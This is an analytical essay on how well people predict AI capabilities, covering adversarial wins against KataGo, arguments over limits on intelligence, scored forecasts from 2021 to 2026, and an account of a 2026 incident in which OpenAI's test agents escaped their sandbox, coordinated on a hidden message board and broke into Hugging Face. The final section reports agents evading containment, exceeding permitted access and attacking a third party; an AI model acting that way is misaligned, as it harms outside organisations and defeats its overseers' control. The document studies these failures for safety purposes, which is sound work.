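Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who worked with the group, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo in early 2023 without a computer's help during play. He also used the trick to beat Leela Zero, another leading program.

This result does not fit the rating scale that made confident predictions possible. A player who scores 97% should be rated about 600 points above its opponent. That would put the second program 600 points above KataGo, which is well above every professional, yet the second program lost to amateurs. A single rating therefore cannot capture strength at Go once players look for an opponent's particular weaknesses. A spectator who knew KataGo's rating would have bet heavily on it against Pelrine and lost. Yudkowsky's claim that the weaker observer can predict the winner held for the opponents KataGo was used to, but failed for one who had prepared specially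 for it.

The fault has been hard to fix. KataGo's developers added examples of the ring attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others. The second was repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and the third was a program built on a different kind of neural network. The defences helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games against the three, respectively. Some of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

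KataGo supports the warning in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even very capable systems fail at tasks that look obvious. But such flaws offer people much less protection than Pelrine's score suggests. To find KataGo's flaw, which nobody found by thinking about Go, the researchers needed an unchanging copy of the program that they could play as often as they liked. A system that detected that it was losing and changed its play, or that acted before anyone had studied it, would not give them that chance. A flaw also protects people only if it causes a blunder when they need one.

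### Limits on what intelligence can do

Several critics accept that machines may become much cleverer than people but deny that this would give the machines much power. Their objections concern physics, time, resources and other people.

No mind can predict a chaotic system precisely far ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every day (an invented figure), measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by about ten days, and another ten days would require another factor of a thousand. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* notes that after about ten days, real forecasts do worse than historical averages for the place and season. An AI system whose plan required a precise long-range prediction of this kind would fail however clever it was. This limit applies to people as much as to machines,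 and it rules out some of the more elaborate stories about machines foreseeing everything. A strategist can still do well by watching what happens and adjusting, as the friend driving to the airport goes round a closed road.

Grace asks how much "headroom" there is above human performance. A machine can't win at tic-tac-toe more often than a careful person, and forks may already be 95% as good as forks can be. She guesses that many important tasks have a lot of headroom, but points out that nobody has shown this. Yudkowsky's side answers that in a contest, a lawyer, a general or a hacker only has to be better than the other side, not near perfect.

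Grace's best objection is that human power doesn't come from individual intelligence. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of today who can have drinks sent from across the oceans. Bob can do this because of knowledge that others built up and institutions that let strangers cooperate. Her other example is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, one of the great mathematicians of the century, working on it. By this argument, we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than any one person to outdo a whole society.

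This is a strong reply to the argument that humans rule the planet because each of them is clever, so a cleverer machine would rule it instead. But its strength depends on there being only a few machines of moderately superhuman ability. Software can be copied, and a hundred thousand copies working together would be closer to the Manhattan Project than to von Neumann. Grace concedes part of this. She expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating, and says the usual argument doesn't settle how much machine thinking there will be in total or how much of it will pursue the machines' own goals.

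She also lists what people have besides intelligence, including money, allies, legal rights and the trust of others. Cleverer people earn only somewhat more than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world. *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to cooperate. By this account, Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard his government as legitimate. A machine nobody trusts would lack this kind of power, but people can hand over authority, and may do so gladly if a system gives good advice. The objection shows more convincingly that a clever machine would need people's cooperation than that it couldn't get it.

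Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, objected in 2017 that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied with the example of the chimpanzee, and added that a machine could exceed people in every dimension that matters. Kelly also criticised "thinkism", his term for the belief that thinking alone can solve problems. Curing ageing, for example, requires experiments on living cells, which take time to grow. He is right that experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but they would slow its human rivals at least as much, and many harmful acts, such as breaking into a computer network, don't need a laboratory.

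The software developer Maciej Cegłowski, another critic, imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier in a talk published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). He argues that even if Hawking knew everything about cats, his intelligence would be no use if the cat refused to go in. Cegłowski also cites the emus of Western Australia as animals that defeated an organised group of humans. When soldiers with machine guns tried to reduce their numbers in 1932, the birds scattered and mostly got away.

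Both examples show that a cleverer party can lose a particular encounter, especially when it is short of time, strength or interest. They are weaker evidence about who prevails in the long run. Most cats that need to see a vet do get there, and people also decide what cats eat and whether they breed. The emus held off a few soldiers, but Australians then tried other methods, including a government bounty. In 1934, hunters claimed it for more than 57,000 emus in six months. The emus could not have prepared for that because they did not know that bounties existed, so if anything the example supports the claim about unlisted options.

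### Whether anything could refute the claim

That claim has its own weakness. Suppose an engineer blocks the ten ways she can think of for a confined AI system to escape, and someone tells her that a cleverer system will think of an eleventh. If she finds and blocks an eleventh, they can say the same about a twelfth. They could say this even if her system could never escape, so the objection gives no information about whether it can.

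Cegłowski distrusts arguments of this sort for a related reason. He imagines visitors in robes who have an unanswerable case that a UFO is coming in two years. Someone who argues with them on the merits may end up convinced, but Cegłowski thinks the robes, the beads and the remote compound should count against them because they suggest a cult. Judging an argument by the people who make it has some merit as a rule for those who know they are easily persuaded, but it is weak evidence about machines, just as calling a sceptic proud is.

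Yudkowsky's best reply is that he never claimed people can know nothing. *Vingean uncertainty* explicitly rejects that view, and the theory makes predictions that can turn out false. Anyone who said in 2020 that Komodo could give any grandmaster a knight and still win was wrong, and so was anyone who said in 2022 that no amateur could beat KataGo. To make the claim testable outside games, its defenders would have to say beforehand which system they mean, what it is trying to do, what it can act on, who opposes it and how long it has. For example, they could predict that "this system will get out of this test environment within a week" instead of saying that "a clever enough system will find a way", which can't be proved false.

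Even so, the reply doesn't cover the systems Yudkowsky worries about most, which nobody can test because they don't exist. For those, the claim can only be a general expectation based on cases such as lions and Go players, and people should be as confident in it as such cases justify. The expectation should become stronger if successive systems keep getting past precautions in ways their designers had not listed, and weaker if determined testers keep failing to find a way past. Counting only the first kind of evidence makes the claim irrefutable, whatever Yudkowsky intended.

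The engineer's position is no better if her only argument is that she can't think of an eleventh way. She needs a limit that holds whatever anyone thinks of. Cegłowski mentions a case where people had one. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere alight by fusing nitrogen. They understood the reactions well enough to calculate a satisfactory margin of safety without imagining every way it might happen. A person who has worked through every position in tic-tac-toe can be just as sure of not losing. No one has a theory that would allow such a calculation for a system that can write software and talk to people.

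## 2021 to 2026: forecasts of AI progress and how they scored

Without a theory that sets limits on what AI systems can do, people have to rely on forecasts. Since 2021, several groups have collected numerical forecasts of AI progress and scored them once the outcomes were known. Testing for bias requires a fair sample of forecasts, and these come much closer to one than a list of famous mistakes does.

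Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, so safety measures lag behind. Scored forecasts of AI test results mostly support the claim that progress is faster than expected. But forecasters have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated what AI does outside tests.

### Steinhardt's contest and the Metaculus tournament

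In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters used Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics contests, and the best system then solved 6.9% of them. Another, MMLU, is a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to postgraduate level. The first forecasts came due in June 2022:

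| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to mislead the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence ranges. Hypermind limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss. In 2021, Steinhardt was surprised by how much progress the forecasters expected on MATH, so his own forecast would have been even further off.

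The MATH result also depended on luck. Google published Minerva, the model that raised the best score from about 7% to 50.3%, on the last day that counted. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

A year later some forecasters had adjusted. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) compared several sets of forecasts for June 2023, including his own. He had slightly overestimated progress on MATH and slightly underestimated it on MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions, was slightly more accurate than his. The Hypermind forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5%. Steinhardt had warned at the time that combining two existing models should already give about 74%, so the Hypermind forecasters had failed to use public information.

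Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested for bias on a larger set of questions commissioned in 2019 by the funder Open Philanthropy. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Prieto calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. Results should spread evenly over the percentiles if forecasts are unbiased and well calibrated, but bunch near the top if forecasters keep underestimating progress.

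Prieto found no evidence of bias across the questions as a whole, but forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. He doubted that all of these questions were about AI progress, since the ones on computing power included a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations. The optimistic forecasts were overprecise, so when they were too high, they were often much too high. Results fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although good calibration would put four times as many in the second range.

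### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. It asked 169 people about threats such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in those subjects and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened with AI:

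| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal.

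A logarithmic score can show how bad these forecasts were. It penalises a forecaster according to the probability *p* that she gave to what actually happened:

penalty = −log₂(p)

Someone who was certain and right pays nothing, and someone who said 50% pays 1 bit. Each further halving of the probability adds another bit. For the Olympiad result, the penalties are:

- Superforecasters: −log₂(0.023) ≈ 5.4 bits
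- Experts: −log₂(0.086) ≈ 3.5 bits

Both groups scored much worse than a 50% forecast would have, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts by almost 2 bits. If no AI system had won gold by then, the superforecasters would have scored slightly better, losing 0.03 bits to the experts' 0.13. Over many questions like this one, the superforecasters' 2.3% would score better than the experts' 8.6% if such events happened less than about 5% of the time. We can't tell from one surprise how often they happen, but this one favours the experts' figure by nearly four to one.

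The other three outcomes differed from the forecasts in the same direction, but all four reflect the rapid improvement of language models, so they are weaker evidence than four independent misses would be.

The same people made the opposite error about climate technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. So the forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

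Another simple rule, predicting no change, also did well in the tournament. This may help explain why superforecasters underestimated AI. Many of them earned their reputations on geopolitical questions, where forecasters usually do better by expecting less change than the headlines suggest.

### Virologists and novices in the laboratory

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a study in which experts again underestimated the pace of AI progress. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team within months of the survey.

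The test consists of questions about how to find and fix problems in laboratory experiments. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8%. The institute concluded that experts were "underestimating current LLM capabilities". But the experts made their forecasts before the result existed, so they had misjudged the pace of progress by five years or more, which is a different mistake from misjudging a system already available to them.

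The institute's other study of biology found the opposite error. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks of the kind needed to reconstruct a virus. It let half of them use only the internet and gave the rest language models as well, some with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete all three core tasks:

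| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the models made no measurable difference. About five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

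Virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, even for novices who had no AI. They seem to have made the same mistake as Kruger and Dunning's strong students, who assumed that others found the test as easy as they did. Superforecasters came closest. In both of the institute's studies that allow a comparison, they expected less of AI than the experts did. This made their forecasts less accurate on the Olympiad question and more accurate here, so caution may explain both results better than any special insight into AI.

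After learning the results, forecasters lowered their prediction to a 7% success rate for novices using language models if the trial were repeated in 2026. Their original prediction was too high, but the new one will be too low if newer models turn out to be much better at guiding novices.

Answering questions about an experiment and getting it to work are different skills. A novice using AI may not know which detail to ask about, or may understand its advice and still contaminate the cells. A forecaster could therefore underestimate AI's score on the virology test and overestimate how much AI would help a novice in the laboratory.

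### Cotra's forecast and the limits of METR's tasks

Cotra forecast how long AI's time horizon would be by the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, that the model can complete about half the time. In January the best measured model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of around five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that rate would reach just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra's median forecast was higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

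Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after its predecessor. In February METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, an increase that would have taken about nine months at the old rate. In March Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after another ten months of such progress. She guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which would require it to double about every three months.

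She did not take the 12-hour figure literally, because METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the old rate of progress, models would take about two years to get from the lower end of that interval to the upper end. The lower end is barely above the previous model's horizon.

METR gets these figures by giving a model many tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This works well when a model passes most of the short tasks and fails most of the long ones. If it passes most of the long ones too, the crossing point depends on few failures, so a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. METR had only 19 software tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR had also often guessed how long people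 would take on long tasks rather than measuring it.

In May METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June it published figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said they weren't robust. METR therefore can't use its current tasks to tell whether the best time horizon at the end of 2026 is nearer 24 hours or 100. Cotra was probably right that she had been too conservative, but it may be impossible to say by how much.

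She also wondered whether horizons of many weeks would mean much. A year-long software project, unlike a one-hour debugging task, is mostly a collection of shorter tasks that can be split among several people. An AI system that could reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much longer projects by dividing them up. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't work fully, because people on a long project benefit from understanding the whole project, but that it might work for a surprising number of projects.

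Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel made a similar error that spring. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked them to forecast the longest task that any model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, a stricter measure than Cotra's. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that METR put Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months, so the panel had in effect continued the trend of 2019 to 2025, although there were already signs of faster growth.

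The panel had missed in the same direction a few months earlier. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems, would reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, or five problems out of 15, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. A reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem, covering three different problems in all, so only two of GPT-5.2's five were new. The experts' forecast was still four years too late, but each problem on the test is worth almost seven percentage points.

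### Programmers, AI 2027, cars and radiologists

METR ran the best-known study in which people expected too much of AI. In this 2025 trial, programmers thought AI tools had saved them time, but METR measured a 19% slowdown, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR also asked outside experts to predict the result. Economists predicted that the tools would cut working time by 39%, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

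Benchmarks don't capture much of what slowed the programmers down. They worked on large, mature projects that they had known for about five years on average, and their code had to satisfy other maintainers as well as pass automated tests. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Programmers from the first trial now seemed to finish tasks about 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits seemed about 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR thought both figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The experts' predictions may have been less wrong by early 2026 than in early 2025, but the follow-up doesn't establish whether the saving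 was close to 38%.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also expected faster progress than occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. It predicted that by mid-2025 the best systems would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The best score at the end of the year was about 81%. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been roughly 65% as fast as forecast, though most of its descriptive predictions were on track. If that pace held, the scenario's events for the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

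The group deserves credit for publishing numerical forecasts that could be proved wrong. It overestimated the pace, but progress at 65% of the speed in *AI 2027* is still much faster than most experts expect. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), on a demanding definition, in 2050.

Forecasts about self-driving cars did worse. In 2016 Ford promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels for ride-hailing by 2021, and John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In 2021 the main driverless taxi service in the United States was Waymo's, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Ford closed its self-driving venture, Argo AI, the next year. In July 2025 Elon Musk said that Tesla would probably offer autonomous rides to half the US population by the end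 of the year, but in December Tesla's service was operating only around Austin and San Francisco. The 2016 forecasts were too early, but anyone who concluded from their failure that driverless taxis would never work was also wrong. By the spring of 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

Also in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. In 2025 American hospitals were still short of radiologists and offering a record number of training places. Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and meant only image analysis. He was right that software would become good at reading scans. But radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and take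 responsibility for the diagnosis, and following his advice would have made the shortage worse.

Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* explains failures like these by arguing that researchers keep expecting too much of AI because people are largely unaware of how complex their own thinking is. Things people do without effort, such as recognising what is happening in a street, seem simple but are very hard for machines. She also criticises the assumption that success at a narrow task is a step towards general intelligence, and the habit of describing programs with words like "read" and "understand", which suggest more ability than the programs have.

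According to Mitchell, the hubris is in thinking that human intelligence must be easy to reproduce. Her explanation fits the forecasting errors quite well. Forecasters underestimated AI at Olympiad mathematics, which most people find extremely hard, and overestimated it at driving and at helping beginners in a laboratory. But forecasters can't use her explanation to predict which skills will stay hard for machines. People also find it easy to read and write ordinary language, yet language models improved at both faster than nearly everyone expected.

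### Which way the errors lean

Most of these cases are ones that somebody thought worth reporting, so a survey with a fixed list of questions is better evidence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted, at the start of 2025, what would happen by the end of the year. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical about AI progress.

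| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
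| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Two of those four were almost exactly as predicted. The fifth result, on SWE-bench Verified, was below the forecast, but it is doubtful that this was an overestimate. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and that at least 59% of those 138 had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A perfect programmer who neither memorised answers nor guessed what the faulty tests required would have scored at most about 84%.

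The forecasters' largest proportional error was on public concern about technology, which they put at more than three times the actual level. Their largest underestimate was of revenue, partly because the starting value used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024. The correct starting value, for December, was about $6.4 billion in total. Someone who expected that to triple would have predicted $19 billion, which is still far too low. Cotra also underestimated revenue but still came third in the survey.

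The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how much its models could help people make biological and similar weapons. Forecasters gave this a 30% chance, and it happened. Epoch AI counts the forecast as an underestimate of how much models can help people without expertise. But OpenAI sets the rating itself, and the novices in Active Site's trial got no measurable help from models from the same year.

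Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts over 18 months and found a clearer tendency to underestimate progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He also found his own 2025 predictions too slow. He thought a reader would have done well to assume that what company leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

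The way people choose forecasting questions makes underestimation look more common than it is. Researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail, because a test that every system passes is no use to them. When the best score on MATH was 6.9%, a forecast could be too high by at most a few points if there was no progress that year, but too low by 80 if progress was fast. The best score so far also can't fall. A careful forecaster would allow for this, so it doesn't explain why results keep landing above the median forecast. But it does mean that the misses people remember are mostly underestimates.

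Forecasts of dates have a similar problem. If experts say that AI will do something after 2030 and it happens in 2025, their forecast was clearly too late, but if it won't happen until 2045, nobody can show yet that their forecast was too early. The institute's biology study covered 13 possible capabilities, and in 2025 it could report only on those that had arrived early. The old predictions of human-level AI had the opposite problem, because by 2012 they could only have turned out too early.

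In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that too few forecasts have resolved to judge anyone's calibration, and that leading benchmarks often become useless within two years. They also report that, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Forecasters who make full use of what they know should move their dates later about as often as earlier, so repeated moves towards earlier dates would suggest that they respond to progress too slowly. A single large move after the release of ChatGPT is weaker evidence of this. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour at 2116, 69 years after their date for machines outperforming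 people at every task, so their answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

Even allowing for all this, forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 have tended to underestimate progress. This holds across different years and platforms, and among people with money or reputation at stake. The tendency is strongest among generalist forecasters and much weaker among people who follow AI closely, some of whom have also overestimated progress. Many of the errors probably came from extrapolating an old trend after progress had sped up, so pride isn't needed to explain them.

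Forecasts of practical effects show no such consistent bias. People overestimated how much AI would help programmers and laboratory novices, and expected too much of self-driving cars and radiology software, but they greatly underestimated AI revenue. Revenue shows that customers want a product but doesn't directly measure how much it helps them. The programmers in METR's first trial, for example, would presumably have kept paying for tools that slowed them down. A forecaster who treats a benchmark score as a measure of usefulness can predict too low a score and still expect too much of the system.

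This gap is more reassuring about the danger of some tasks than others. A novice with a good answer from a chatbot still has to keep cells alive, and a programmer's code still has to satisfy colleagues, but a hacker's code only has to work, and an AI system can immediately test whether it does. Hacking was also the benchmark on which the 2025 forecasters most underestimated progress. Some had expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, but others had thought the tasks were too hard.

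## 2026: when AI developers misjudged their own systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools over many steps, with little human direction. The forecasters who underestimated AI's progress at hacking were predicting systems that did not exist yet, but OpenAI's staff had built these agents and had records of what the agents were doing. Even so, the staff took about a week to discover that the agents were responsible.

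The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that tests whether AI systems can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran them in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking so that it could measure their full capabilities. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but most ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

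### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

OpenAI described the sequence of events in a technical report on 26 August. Its post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds some detail.

| Date | What staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | Training and testing went on |
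| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to agents using the message board during an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
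| 11–13 July | Nobody noticed the agents breaking into Hugging Face | Nothing |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to find out whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another alert pointed to unusual activity on OpenAI's network | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

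The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models, and OpenAI says they did not affect its customers' data.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. They identified about 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 that went on to join the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

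Staff may have let the tests continue because they underestimated what the agents could do, because they underestimated what the agents would do without being asked, or because they knew enough but failed to act. These explanations can overlap, and different people at OpenAI may have made different mistakes.

### Whether staff underrated the agents' abilities

OpenAI writes that the controls on its test environment reflected its "understanding of the threat at the time". The company had not fully sealed the environment because some tasks required software packages or web pages. It adds that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, which suggests that its own defences had relied on that assumption.

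The repairs in early July also suggest that staff underrated the agents. Staff closed the escape routes they had found, but after the tests resumed, agents had used another route to reach the internet by the first minutes of 8 July.

OpenAI later found that many more routes were available. After the incident, it cut most of the connections between its training systems and the outside world, but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. It then had AI agents attack the remaining connections. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described sandboxes as one of several layers of protection.

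The main evidence against this explanation is that the models' abilities were already public knowledge. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argues that earlier tests gave good reason to expect that such models could carry out this kind of attack with their safeguards off. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company network, in attacks it estimated would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking skills, had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found several previously unknown weaknesses in real products, including widely used software. Both models were also far above the earlier trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

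Epoch AI made this case on 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement, so it already knew which results mattered. But other people had produced those results before anyone knew of the break-in, which makes them much better evidence than a prediction remembered afterwards. Epoch AI claims that the ability was foreseeable, but grants that the details were not.

OpenAI had its own reason to expect this ability, since it was running ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. The sandbox would contain the agents only if their skill was below the level the test was designed to detect.

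Staff could also have judged a single agent correctly and still misjudged the test as a whole. Suppose, with an invented figure, that each agent has one chance in a thousand of finding a way out. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them gets out is

1 − 0.999^1200 ≈ 0.70

An engineer could correctly judge that an escape from any given run was very unlikely, and the test as a whole would still probably fail. The real agents were also connected, so once one had found a way out, it could tell hundreds of others.

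Average scores can mislead people in a similar way, because someone defending a network has to plan for the best attempt rather than the average one. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for security professionals, urges a sense of proportion and notes that the strongest models solve only about 10–20% of the tasks on benchmarks such as ExploitGym. But OpenAI says that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models in any attempt, which means that at least one model had solved each of the other 700 (78%).

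OpenAI therefore probably knew that its models could break into well-defended systems. It seems to have underestimated what large numbers of them could do with a lot of time and a way to share discoveries. Epoch AI's evidence doesn't cover that, because none of the results it cites involved hundreds of agents pooling their work.

### Whether staff underrated what the agents would do unasked

OpenAI now attributes the incident mainly to the models' propensities rather than their capabilities. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company at first understood it "primarily as a security issue", but later concluded that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies when their tasks were hard. The response on 5 July fits this account. Staff treated the compromise as a software fault, repaired the software and restarted the tests without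 dealing with whatever was making the agents look for a way out.

The behaviour depended heavily on circumstances. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. After the incident, OpenAI found that models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software of its public products. OpenAI has an interest in showing its products are safe, and it calls some of these experiments preliminary. But if the figure is even roughly right, staff who knew the models mainly as products would have had a misleading idea of how they behaved in tests.

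Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thought the mistake was to judge the model's intent only once, at the start of the test. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), he said that a long task can create new risks as it proceeds, so people should reassess it whenever the system gains a new ability. He was partly guessing at what staff had done, because he spoke a month before OpenAI published its timeline. The timeline supports him, since it shows that staff had at least three chances to reassess the agents before the break-in.

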